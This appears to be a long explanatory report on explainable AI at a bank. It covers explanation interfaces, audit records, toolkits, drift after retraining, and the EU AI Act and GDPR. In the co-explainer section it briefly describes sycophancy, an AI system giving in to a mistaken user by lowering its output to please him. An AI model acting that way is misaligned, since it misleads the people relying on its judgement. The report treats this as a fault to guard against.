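At the pump company, organisation-wide learning would mean telling designers why certain parts fail, so they can build better pumps. A bank could similarly use cases of failed direct debits to improve how it helps customers switch banks.

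Herrmann suggests that more organisational effort gives staff more influence over AI, but acknowledges that he has not tested the patterns empirically. The cases don't show how many breakdowns joint explanation prevented or whether the savings covered its cost. Maintenance also has an advantage over lending, because a technician can inspect the pump and often learn within days whether the alert was right. For a bank, joint explanation is probably worth the effort for recurring problems but not for ordinary refusals, where the low-effort pattern may be enough if the officer can escalate a case.

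### The co-explainer proposal

Herrera and colleagues propose to build the exchange between reviewers and the organisation into the AI system itself. Their *co-explainer* would work in a loop:

1. It explains an output.
2. A person questions or challenges the explanation.
3. It provides more evidence, shows how uncertain the output is, records the challenge and passes on disputed cases.
4. The organisation oversees the process through audits, dashboards and rules about which role receives which explanation.

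The third step includes a safeguard against *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with mistaken users. If the loan officer writes that the refusal is unfair, the co-explainer should keep the original output on record rather than lower the score to please him. It should show which features drove the refusal and what would change it. If the dispute remains, it should send the case to someone with the authority to settle it. For disputes about values, such as how much risk the bank should accept to help people in difficulty, the co-explainer should set out the competing assumptions and leave the decision to people.

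*Co-Explainers* is a position paper that explicitly offers a framework, not an empirical evaluation. It relies on other people's research, including a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which experts in manufacturing and medicine performed better with explainable AI than with opaque AI. The study supports giving experts explanations for some tasks, but it didn't test the loop. The paper also cites He and colleagues' work on conversational explanations as a step in the same direction. In their loan experiment, however, such conversations made people abandon more of their own correct decisions. A co-explainer might have the same effect, because it too would answer challenges with fluent reasons.

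The most promising part of the proposal is that it sends challenges to someone who can act on them, which the systems tested by He and colleagues did not do. A bank could try this without building the rest. For six months, it could send the challenges from half its branches to a validator who must reply, and simply store those from the other half. It could then compare how many model faults the developers found and corrected because of each set.

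## Software and records behind an explanation interface

A validator can only answer a reviewer's challenge if she can see what the reviewer saw. If the loan officer's objection about the failed direct debit reaches her three months later, she needs the applicant's file as it was when the officer reviewed it, the model that scored it, the chart on his screen and the what-if queries he ran. A library such as SHAP calculates the numbers and draws the chart, but the bank needs other software to store these records, control who can open them and send the case to the right person.

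AWS's *Clarify availability change* illustrates how much other software an explanation tool can need. It explains how customers can replace SageMaker Clarify, Amazon's service for explaining models and checking them for bias. Installing SHAP takes one command, but the example systems that AWS recommends around it use eight AWS cloud services, for tasks such as scheduling calculations, storing results and sending alerts.

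### The parts of an explanation system

X-SYS is a *reference architecture*, a general plan of the parts a system needs and how they connect. Labarta and colleagues, most of them at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, designed it for systems in which people question a model repeatedly. Their starting example is someone using LIME to debug a medical model. This person waits a long time for each explanation, can't trace which version of the model produced a bad result, has to rebuild the software to add another method, and can't serve colleagues who need different explanations. Each problem corresponds to a quality that the system should have:

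- *responsiveness*: it answers within about a second, because longer waits interrupt people's thinking
- *traceability*: staff can find out which model, data and settings produced an explanation, and what people did with it
- *adaptability*: developers can add or replace methods without stopping the system
- *scalability*: it can handle more users, and more kinds of user

The plan divides the work among five components.

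| Component | What it does | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| XUI Services (XUI is short for explanation user interface) | Display explanations and turn clicks into requests | The officer's what-if editor |
| Explanation Services | Run the explanation methods | SHAP and the search for counterfactuals |
| Model Services | Provide scores from identified versions of the model | The default model |
| Data Services | Store files, reference data and past explanations | The woman's application and the reference applicant |
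| Orchestration and Governance | Pass requests between the other parts, check permissions and keep the audit log | A check that this officer may open this case |

Dividing the system into five components lets the bank replace SHAP with another method without redesigning the officer's screen. A small bank could run all five as one program, while a large one could run them separately.

### One what-if query, step by step

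Suppose the officer at the bank changes the woman's missed payments from one to zero. According to Labarta and colleagues, a query like this requires fast recalculation, stored results, checks on the altered values, and a link between inputs and outputs.

| Component | What happens | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|
| XUI Services | The screen sends the case number, the changed value and the version of the model behind the 0.90 | Who asked, and when |
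| Orchestration and Governance | The software checks the officer's permission and looks for a stored answer to the same query | Whether it allowed the request |
| Data Services | The software retrieves the file as the model first scored it | An identifier for that copy |
| Explanation Services | The software alters a copy of the file and checks that the result makes sense | Every altered value |
| Model Services | The same version of the model scores the altered file at 0.40 | The version and the score |
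| XUI Services | The screen shows 0.40 beside 0.90, with the change that produced it | What the officer saw |

The check in the fourth row matters because features can depend on each other. If the file also contains the number of months since the last missed payment, the software has to clear that value too. Otherwise the model would score a contradictory record, which shows no missed payments but also shows one four months ago.

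A what-if query needs only one new score, so the officer gets his answer almost at once. SHAP can take much longer. Suppose the bank's model scores 10,000 files a second and KernelSHAP uses 2,000 hybrid files per applicant. With one reference applicant, the chart takes 0.2 seconds. If the bank compares each applicant with 100 reference applicants and averages the results, the chart needs 200,000 scores and takes 20 seconds. At 20 seconds each, the charts for a day's 80 refusals would take about 27 minutes, and the bank could calculate them overnight. It could also prepare the partial dependence plots in advance, so that only the officer's own queries need to run while he waits.

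If the software stores a chart under the case number alone, it may later show that chart beside a score from a newer model. It should therefore also file each result under the model version and the copy of the data.

### SemanticLens, the one implementation

Labarta and colleagues have built one system to this plan. SemanticLens lets people search and adjust the internal components of models that process images. A user who types "pasta", for instance, finds a component that responds to pictures of carbonara. In one example, someone had added the word "regular" to an image of a melanoma, a type of skin cancer, and the model no longer recognised the cancer. SemanticLens showed which component was reacting to the text. The user can rescale a component's activation $a$ with a slider $m$ between −1 and 1:

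$$a' = a(1+m)$$

Setting $m$ to −1 switched the component off, and the prediction returned to melanoma.

To respond quickly, the system computes the descriptions and pictures of components in advance and runs only searches and adjustments live. The screen and the other software exchange messages in fixed formats, so developers can change either side as long as they keep to the format. Labarta and colleagues argue that the same formats make it easier to add servers, but they report no test under heavy use.

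Traceability is the least complete of the four. The published format for a search request has three fields, which identify the query, the model under study and the model that performs the search. It has no field for the user or the time, so an organisation that needs an audit trail would have to record these elsewhere.

The paper demonstrates SemanticLens through examples but reports no user study or response times. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether X-SYS helps designers or suits other fields, and that it may give too little guidance on security and privacy. X-SYS is a useful checklist of parts for a bank, but there is no evidence yet that a system built this way helps reviewers catch more mistakes.

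### The explanation record

An *explanation record* is a stored explanation together with the model version, data, method and settings that produced it. If the record also includes what the reviewer did, an auditor can follow the whole decision.

| Field | Entry in the loan case | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application 48213, reviewed on 9 June 2026 | To find the case and match it to a complaint |
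| Model version | Default model 3.2, with a fingerprint of its file | To run the same model again |
| Data snapshot | All her features as the model received them | To use the original values if someone has since corrected her file |
| Method | KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples, SHAP library 0.52.0 | To repeat the calculation |
| Reference data | An applicant with low debt and no missed payment, who scores 0.20 | To know what the chart compares her with |
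| Random seed | 123 | To draw the same samples |
| Output | 0.90, above the 0.50 threshold, so refuse | To check the model's decision |
| Explanation shown | The chart (missed payment 0.425, debt 0.275) and any what-if results | To know what the officer could have noticed |
| Reviewer's action and reason | Officer escalated, manager approved: "Direct debit failed during a change of bank" | To see who changed the decision, and why |

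The method field should include the library's version because updates can change the results. For example, SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a correction in version 0.47.1 for wrong values in tree models when data was missing. SHAP sometimes uses only a sample of the reference data it receives, and since version 0.52.0 it has logged a message when it does. The record should contain the reference data that SHAP actually used.

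The random seed affects the results of methods that use sampling. The introductory example in Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* fixes its seeds so that users get the same results each time. Some of Captum's methods also return an estimate of their approximation error, which the record should include when available.

If the model version is missing, the auditor may not be able to tell what the refusal depended on, because two models can produce the same score and SHAP chart but require different changes for approval. The auditor could not narrow down the possibilities from the chart alone, but could if the officer had run a what-if query.

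If the reference data is missing and the auditor gets different values when she recalculates the chart, she can't tell whether the original chart was wrong or compared the woman with different people.

Without a copy of the explanation shown, the auditor could recalculate the value of every feature but wouldn't know which ones the officer saw. If the screen displayed only the top three reasons and the applicant's postcode came fourth, she couldn't tell whether the officer had ignored that suspicious reason or never seen it.

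A record of a contract summary must contain the full contract, request, summary and citations, because running the language model again may produce different text. Even a complete record can't prove that a reviewer thought about the explanation, because an officer who types "agree with model" eighty times a day can still fill in every field. European law requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but a bank would need most of these fields anyway to investigate a complaint.

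### Toolkits and their support

A bank that wants to keep explanations for years has to consider whether the software that produces them will still work. The comparison below covers six widely known tools as of October 2026 and uses documentation from their maintainers, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and AI Explainability 360, an open-source project that began at IBM.

| Tool | What it explains | Support |
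|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Predictions of many kinds of model, with a fast method for decision trees | Active, with version 0.52.0 released in May 2026 |
| Captum | Neural networks built with PyTorch, including their layers and neurons | Library available as version 0.9.0; its visual interface, Captum Insights, ended after version 0.8.0 |
| AI Explainability 360 | Models of tables, text, images and time series | Version 0.3.0 available, but some parts need Python 3.6 |
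| Responsible AI dashboard (Microsoft) | Predictive models of tabular data built to work with scikit-learn | Documented in December 2025 with no retirement date; status in late 2026 unconfirmed |
| SageMaker Clarify (AWS) | Feature attributions and bias in predictive models; quality of language models | Closed to new customers since 30 July 2026, with no new features planned |
| Vertex Explainable AI (Google Cloud) | Predictions of models on Google's Vertex AI platform | Deprecated in March 2026, with shutdown on 16 March 2027 |

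AWS and Google both direct customers to SHAP, and Google also suggests LIME. The methods are therefore still available, but new customers have to assemble more of the surrounding system themselves. According to Classmethod (2026), a consultancy, AWS also closed two related services to new customers on 30 July: Model Monitor, which tracks deployed models, and A2I, which sends predictions to human reviewers.

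A tool can also fall behind without an official end date. In 2025, Snyk, a security company, rated maintenance of the package behind Microsoft's dashboard as inactive. The package's latest release was in July 2024, and DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, still listed no newer one in May 2026. AI Explainability 360 lists its SHAP component for Python 3.6, but SHAP itself has required Python 3.11 or later since version 0.50.0. Anyone who runs the component on Python 3.6, as documented, therefore misses recent corrections to SHAP.

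The tools are also meant for different users. Captum is mainly for developers and researchers. Microsoft's dashboard combines explanations, error analysis and counterfactuals for data scientists, product managers and risk officers. It shows up to 5,000 cases and can export a summary as a PDF. This could suit the bank's validator, but an officer with a queue of applications needs a screen that shows one case at a time.

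When a service ends, customers can lose access to explanations they expected to keep. In Microsoft Q&A's *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* (2025), a customer asks where the charts have gone. Microsoft's support staff reply that the company has removed the whole explanations tab, a change it announced 18 months earlier.

Clarify's customers are better off because Clarify saves its SHAP values as ordinary files in their own storage. AWS advises them to keep these files if they need an audit trail. But the files don't include what a reviewer saw or decided, so the bank still has to store that information itself.

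### Models that the bank can't inspect

X-SYS assumes that Model Services can supply a version identifier, the origin of the training data, performance figures and, for some methods, internal activations. A bank that buys credit scores from a vendor over the internet may receive only the score. It can still use what-if queries, LIME and KernelSHAP, which need only scores, but not methods that use gradients or activations. At a penny per score, a SHAP chart that uses 2,000 hybrid files would cost £20.

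Without a reliable version identifier, the bank may not know that the vendor has changed the model. As a precaution, the bank can score the same 200 made-up applicants every morning. If any score changes, the bank knows that something is different, but even if none does, the vendor may still have changed how the model treats other people. If a change affects 1% of applicants, a random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of including none of them.

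This check also can't bring back the old model. To keep it available, the contract would have to require the vendor to name each version, announce changes, and keep old versions running for as long as applicants might complain. If the vendor refuses, the bank can store the score and the explanation it showed the officer, but no auditor will be able to repeat the calculation.

### What explanations can give away

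Some explanations reveal other people's data. A list of similar past cases contains details of earlier customers, and an officer in a small town might recognise one of them. Microsoft's what-if tool shows the closest data points that received a different prediction, and at a bank these could be real applicants. The bank can reduce the risk by removing details or using a made-up reference applicant.

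Explanations can also reveal how the model works. Someone who sees exact scores can work out every weight in a logistic regression with 20 features from 21 well-chosen queries. Even someone who sees only "approve" or "refuse" can find a debt limit between £0 and £50,000 to the nearest £100 in nine queries, by halving the range each time. Applicants could use this limit to decide how much debt to pay off, or what to put on a false application.

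The bank can limit the number of queries and set different permissions for each role. In X-SYS, both tasks belong to Orchestration and Governance. One possible arrangement is:

| Role | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her own data, the main reasons and changes she could make | No unlimited what-if queries |
| Loan officer | All explanations and what-if queries for his own cases | Past cases without names or identifying details |
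| Validator | The model, the reference data and records from many cases | Names only when an investigation needs them |
| Developer | The model's internals and test data | No customer names, and no changes to stored records |
| Auditor | Complete records, including who opened them | Reading only |

Complete records need the most protection because they combine a customer's finances with the officer's name and reasons. But hiding too much would make the explanations less useful for review. For example, an officer can't interpret a SHAP chart without seeing the reference applicant it used, and hiding that applicant has no privacy benefit if the applicant is made up.

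## How explanations go out of date

An explanation can be accurate when the bank records it and wrong a year later. Suppose the bank had refused the woman's application and told her that without the missed payment she would have scored 0.40. She waits until the missed payment drops off her record, then applies again. By then the bank has replaced model 3.2 with a retrained version, 3.3.

| | Neither problem | High debt only | Missed payment only | Both |
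|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Model 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

With only high debt left on her file, she scores 0.55 and the bank refuses her again. Re-scoring her original file would not have revealed the problem, because both versions of the model give it 0.90. But its SHAP chart would have changed, with debt rising from 0.275 to 0.35 and the missed payment falling from 0.425 to 0.35.

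### Four causes

An explanation can become outdated even without retraining, because the incoming data can change. Researchers call this *data drift*. If the share of applicants with a missed payment rises from one in five to two in five, the partial dependence plot for debt should run from 0.34 to 0.60 instead of from 0.27 to 0.50. An explanation of one application is still correct, because the model gives the same file the same score, but averages across all applicants are no longer correct.

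*The relation between the data and the outcome* can also change, which is called *concept drift*. Suppose banks start moving direct debits automatically when customers switch. Reliable customers then miss fewer payments by accident, so a missed payment becomes a stronger sign of trouble. Model 3.2 still gives it the old weight, so SHAP accurately describes a calculation that no longer reflects the current relation. The bank can find this out only from repayments.

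*The model* can change when the bank retrains it or a vendor replaces it. *The explanation method or its reference data* can also change. If a developer switches to a different reference applicant, a validator comparing the woman's new chart with last month's could easily mistake the difference for a change in the model.

These causes often occur together, since banks tend to retrain a model because the data has changed. To isolate one cause, a validator has to hold the others fixed, for example by running both versions of the model on the same files with the same reference applicant.

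### Old explanations of a new model

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured how well explanations from an old fraud model describe the models that replace it. The study sorted a public set of transactions by time, used the earliest 354,324 for training and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054. The models were *isolation forests*, which split the data at random and treat a transaction as suspicious if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the others. The explanation method, ExIFFI, credits the features used in those splits.

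Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution in the later windows. Two tests found no significant change in the relation between the features and fraud, so the change was close to pure data drift, although such tests can miss a real one.

Ozechi then used a version of the feature-replacement test. For each transaction, the software took the five features that the explanation ranked highest, replaced their values with medians from the training period, and recorded how far the score moved. For the fixed model and its own explanations, the average movement fell by 9.1% from the first window to the last. In the more important comparison, Ozechi tested the old model's explanations on models retrained on newer data.

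| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of old explanations, as a share of the current model's own | 75% | 72% | 77% | 72% |
| Effect of old explanations, compared with random features | 14 times | 15 times | 16 times | 14 times |

The old explanations still identified features that mattered, but their effect was about a quarter smaller than that of new ones. Ozechi recommends producing new explanations after every update, which is sensible and usually takes few resources.

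Whether drift caused the gap is less clear. The gap was already there in the first window and didn't grow, as one would expect if it came mostly from replacing one model with another. Isolation forests use random splits, so two forests trained on the same old data might also disagree about the top features, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

Ozechi also argues that monitoring how well a model detects fraud can miss a loss of faithfulness in its explanations. In this experiment, though, detection fell much further than faithfulness. The fixed model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of its alarms that were right, dropped from 0.27 to 0.20. A bank watching only that score would have known something was wrong.

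The evidence comes from one author, one dataset, one model family and one explanation method. The test covered only the top five features, which held about 18% of the total attribution, so most of each explanation went unexamined. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the new models were trained on one window or on all the data so far.

### Lists of top features

Because outcomes arrive late, a bank might use changes in the explanations as an early warning. FMMO, the monitoring system by Zafar and colleagues, combines this idea with other checks:

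1. Calculate the most important features on the original data, using both TreeSHAP and a surrogate tree.
2. Do the same on newer data, without retraining the model.
3. Compare the two lists from each method.
4. Test whether the data has drifted, and estimate the model's performance from its own confidence.
5. Call for an audit if any of these checks crosses its threshold.

The third step uses two measures. *Jaccard similarity* is the number of features that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. *Rank agreement* is the share of positions that hold the same feature in both lists.

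| Position | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments | Debt |
| 2 | Debt | Missed payments |
| 3 | Income | Income |
| 4 | Loan size | Loan size |
| 5 | Years in current job | Age of oldest account |

The lists share four features and contain six different ones between them, while two of the five positions match:

$$J = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67, \qquad \text{rank agreement} = \frac{2}{5} = 0.40$$

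Zafar and colleagues got the same two figures for an XGBoost model. They trained it on American household spending from 2017 to 2019 and applied it to data from 2020, when the pandemic had changed how people spent money.

Both measures can mislead. If a new feature ranks first and moves the others down one place, rank agreement falls to zero even though the other features keep their relative order. Neither measure depends on the size of the attributions. Debt and missed payments would remain on the list under model 3.3, so the Jaccard similarity could be 100% even though the advice in the woman's letter no longer works.

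The most serious example is a model that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Zafar and colleagues altered the age and race entries and measured the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model had flagged.

| | False positives before | False positives after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 37.8% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
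| Privileged group | 10.2% | 36.2% | 68.0% | 63.6% |

The gap in false positives between the groups grew from about 28 to 34 percentage points. TreeSHAP's top five features did not reveal this, because age was not among them before or after. An auditor who relied on a stable list could have approved a model that had become much harsher, especially towards the protected group.

The SHAP explanation was still correct here. The model was the same, and a faithful description of it need not show that the new data leads to more false accusations. The bank needs outcomes for each group to find that out. FMMO can't calculate false positives without outcomes either, so it would indicate that an audit was needed without showing who had been harmed.

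The surrogate tree changed, and age dropped out of its top five features. But the researchers fitted a new tree to the disturbed data. Small trees can change a lot between ordinary samples, and the researchers don't report how much this one varies without drift. All 22 tests in their main comparison ended in an alert, including some in which the model ranked people about as accurately as before. Most of the drift was artificial noise. The researchers acknowledge that they need tests where no alert should occur, and until someone runs them, nobody can say how many false alarms a bank would get.

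### Distributions of explanations

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) found in *Explanation Shift* that changes in SHAP values can be a sensitive warning. Their method calculates SHAP values for individual old and new cases, instead of comparing a short list of averages, then trains a classifier on those values to predict which period each case came from. The classifier's *AUC* is the probability that it ranks a random new case as newer than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means it can't distinguish the periods.

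The loan model shows why this can reveal more than a list. Suppose the bank still uses model 3.2, but the mix of applicants changes as follows.

| Applicants | Last year | This year | SHAP value for debt | SHAP value for missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 60 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| High debt only | 20 | 10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Both | 5 | 15 | 0.275 | 0.425 |

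In both years, 25 of the 100 applicants have high debt, 20 have a missed payment and the model refuses 20. The missed payment has the larger average SHAP value both times, so Jaccard similarity and rank agreement are 100%. But three times as many applicants have both problems in the second year. A flexible classifier using the SHAP values could tell the two years apart with an AUC of 0.63. A linear classifier, the kind Mougan and colleagues used for simplicity, could reach only about 0.55, so the warning also depends on the choice of classifier.

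In one experiment, the correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.2 while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. Tests on the separate features found no change, but the SHAP values differed clearly. In another, only a feature that the model didn't use changed, and the SHAP values correctly stayed the same. A third experiment used a model of commuting times, trained on Californians in 2014, on data from 2018. The AUC was closest to its original level for California and furthest from it for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

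These results are compatible with those of Zafar and colleagues, because a top-five list discards most of the information the classifier uses. But a more sensitive alarm isn't necessarily more useful, because with 50,000 cases in each sample, as in the correlation experiment, even a small and harmless change can be statistically significant. Mougan and colleagues point out that their method can't detect concept drift. For example, if missed payments became a stronger sign of default, model 3.2 would produce the same SHAP values as before.

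### Comparing two versions of a model

Before switching to model 3.3, the validator can ask what it does differently on the same applications. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract the old model's attributions from the new one's. They calculate each attribution by setting one feature to its reference value and measuring how far the score falls:

$$\phi_j(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } j \text{ at its reference value}), \qquad \Delta\phi_j = \phi_j^{\text{new}} - \phi_j^{\text{old}}$$

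They use log-odds or a similar score, but probabilities are easier to follow in the loan case.

| | Model 3.2 | Model 3.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Debt | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 | 0 |
| Score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The −0.15 is the useful result for the validator. Removing the missed payment now lowers the score by less, which is why the woman's second application failed. Hemmat and Fatemi use the same reference values for both versions, so a difference between the versions can't come from a change in those values.

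They suggest rules for sorting updates. An update is probably harmless if the attributions barely change and the top ten features overlap by more than 90%. It needs investigation if the attributions change substantially but those changes have little relation to where the scores changed. The woman's file fits the second pattern. They recommend going ahead with an update when large changes in attribution and score occur together, provided that accuracy improves and a person has first checked a few cases.

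Hemmat and Fatemi tried the method on 45 pairs of models, using small datasets about tumours, wines and handwritten digits. Changes that should make no difference, such as a different way of searching for the same neighbours, left the top ten features identical. Deeper changes to a model's structure often produced large differences. These results suggest that the measurements work as intended, but Hemmat and Fatemi varied only the models' settings, not the training data, and didn't test whether the rules separate good updates from harmful ones. The wine data also has only 13 features, so any two top-ten lists must share at least seven, which makes a high overlap less impressive there.

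### Advice that survives retraining

An audit can show the bank that its old letters are no longer accurate, but by then applicants may have spent months following them. The bank could also give advice that is more likely to still work after an update. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested several ways to do this on four datasets. They used five neural networks per dataset and made 200 altered versions of each, including networks with a different random start, different training data or a different structure. They then checked whether counterfactuals written for the original network still worked on the altered versions.

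On HELOC, a dataset of 8,291 credit records, the results were:

| Method | Counterfactuals that still worked | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change, after Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest favourable case | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 0.959 |

The last column shows the average change across all features, with each change divided by how much that feature usually varies. Almost half of the smallest-change counterfactuals failed, although even the most disruptive kinds of retraining altered only about 5% of predictions on average across the four datasets.

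RobX looks for a safer counterfactual than one just past the threshold. It creates slightly altered copies of a proposed counterfactual and accepts the proposal only if the current model gives the copies consistently favourable scores. Otherwise it moves the proposal towards a nearby favourable case from the training data. The resulting change is about twice as large. The bank could have given the woman safer advice too. Both versions of its model give 0.20 to someone with low debt and no missed payment, so a letter recommending both changes would have remained valid after the retraining, but she would have had to do more than model 3.2 required.

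*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) introduces BetaRCE, which estimates the chance that a counterfactual will stay valid under a chosen range of model changes. The paper notes that no counterfactual can stay valid under arbitrarily large changes. In *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) proved that calculating robustness to plausible changes in a neural network's parameters is NP-complete. This in practice rules out an exact method for large networks, so they estimate robustness by sampling. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) instead presents a method that trains the model and its explainer together, so that counterfactuals provably stay valid after small updates.

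A guarantee covers only the kind of change it assumes. When Kostrzewa and Zięba tested the method by Marzari and colleagues on breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived small changes to the parameters, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. RobX's 100% was measured only on altered networks from the same four datasets, none of which included a recession, and the experiment didn't check whether people could make the recommended changes.

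The bank can also act when it updates the model. If it has kept its explanation records, it can re-score every counterfactual from the past year with model 3.3 and write to the people whose advice no longer works. Or it could honour the old letters for a fixed period by using model 3.2 for anyone who followed them. Applicants would then get what they were promised, but the bank would make some loans that model 3.3 scores as too risky.

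### A surrogate with a documented history

Each of these methods answers a separate question, and an auditor may also want one continuous account of how the model behaved. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a surrogate that must agree with every output recorded so far, so software updates it whenever a new output conflicts with it. Ordinary surrogates can be wrong about some recorded outputs. The full record has five parts: the observed inputs and outputs, the kind of readable rules allowed, the procedures for building and revising them, the current surrogate, and documentation of all these choices.

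The demonstration used a neural network that predicts the age group of an abalone, a type of shellfish, from its measurements. LIME picks up to three important features for each case, and each rule sets a range for those features. If a new case lies outside the existing rules, the software widens one or adds another. If a rule gives the wrong answer, the software breaks it up and reassigns its cases. After 4,177 cases, the surrogate had 20 rules, and 187 cases had triggered an update.

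At the bank, such a record would let an auditor trace a rule to the applications that shaped it and see when it changed. It would also contain LIME's version and settings, which would help the auditor distinguish a change in the method from a change in the model. But a rule that agrees with past cases may not agree with the next one. The rules can also vary between runs because LIME's explanations do.

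The proposal's largest limitation is that it assumes a fixed model. Müller and colleagues say that a retrained model would need a new record, although it could reuse the old inputs. The bank could therefore run its stored applications through model 3.3 and list the rules that fail, such as a rule approving applicants with high debt and no missed payment. How to maintain the surrogate efficiently through repeated retraining is a question for future work.

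### When a vendor changes a language model

Explanations of the bank's contract summaries can go out of date for the same four reasons. Suppliers may start sending a new kind of contract, or a change in the law may alter what a familiar clause means. The vendor may replace the model. It may also change the explanation, as Anthropic did when it moved from full reasoning traces to summaries.

There is little direct evidence on how to check for such changes. Mougan and colleagues do not establish whether their method would work for text, and Hemmat and Fatemi leave language models to future work. But the bank can adapt the checks used for predictive models by keeping a fixed set of contracts whose terms its lawyers have already confirmed.

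| Check for the loan model | Equivalent for the language model | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same files with both versions | Summarise the same contracts with both versions | Wrong claims and missing terms |
| Compare attributions | Compare citations | Citation precision and supported coverage |
| Replace the top features | Change "30 days" to "45 days" in a clause that the model cites | How often the summary changes to match |
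| Re-score old counterfactuals | Repeat requests that the lawyers reworded to avoid past mistakes | Whether those mistakes return |
| Check the probabilities against outcomes | Check stated confidence against the contracts | How many claims with 90% confidence are true |
| Compare decisions on test files | Give the agent the same task in a test system | Tool calls, and whether its report matches the log |

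These comparisons need more repetition than those for the loan model. The bank should first run the old version twice to see how much its results vary without any update. Suppose the new version gets the notice period wrong in six contracts that the old version got right, and gets it right in one that the old version got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. The lawyers should test more contracts before blaming the update, but they can check notice periods more carefully in the meantime.

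If the vendor has withdrawn the old version, the bank can compare the new one only with stored results. So it should run the test set before any announced change, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced ones.

When the vendor updates the model, the lawyers' knowledge of its weaknesses can go out of date, although stored summaries don't become wrong, because the contracts they describe haven't changed. If the old version often confused notice periods, the lawyers will have learned to check those first. The new version may get notice periods right but leave out automatic renewals, which the lawyers have had no reason to look for.

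## Legal duties and maintenance plans

Nobody at the bank will keep re-scoring old letters or testing a vendor's new model unless someone has the job, the time and a deadline. A *maintenance plan* sets these out in a written schedule of checks, thresholds, owners and actions for a deployed model, its explanations and its reviewers. The law requires some of the contents but lets the bank decide how often to check and what counts as failure.

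### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. This covers the loan model when it assesses European applicants, but not the tool that summarises supplier contracts. Some duties fall on the *provider*, who develops the system or puts their own name on it, and others on the *deployer*, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model has both sets of duties.

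| Article | Who must act | What the article requires | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | A log of scores and model versions |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that help deployers interpret outputs, covering accuracy, limits, oversight and maintenance | A guide to what 0.90 means and how often to check it |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override outputs and stop the system | A screen on which the officer can question and overturn a refusal |
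| 26 | Deployer | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support; monitoring; logs kept for at least six months | Trained officers with time to review |
| 72 | Provider | A plan for collecting and analysing performance data after release | Comparing predicted defaults with repayments |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision with serious adverse effects | An answer to the refused applicant |

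These duties are less specific than a validator might want. Article 12 doesn't require the bank to store the SHAP chart the officer saw, so a system could comply without keeping a full explanation record. Six months of logs may also be too little if an applicant complains a year later, although banks have separate record-keeping duties under financial law. Article 14 covers what the design enables people to do, but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

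Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). The law moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives European standards bodies time to set out how providers can comply.

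Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26, but Articles 72 and 86 are in a different chapter. Both still depend on which systems count as high-risk, and the delay covers the classification rules. It is therefore unclear how far an applicant could rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and a cautious bank would prepare now to answer her. Providers and deployers must already take measures to support the *AI literacy* of their staff, including reviewers, meaning the knowledge they need to use AI systems sensibly.

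### Data protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The applicant already has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where the law permits such a decision, Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions an explanation only in its non-binding preamble.

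The EU Court of Justice largely settled what explanation people are owed for automated decisions on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

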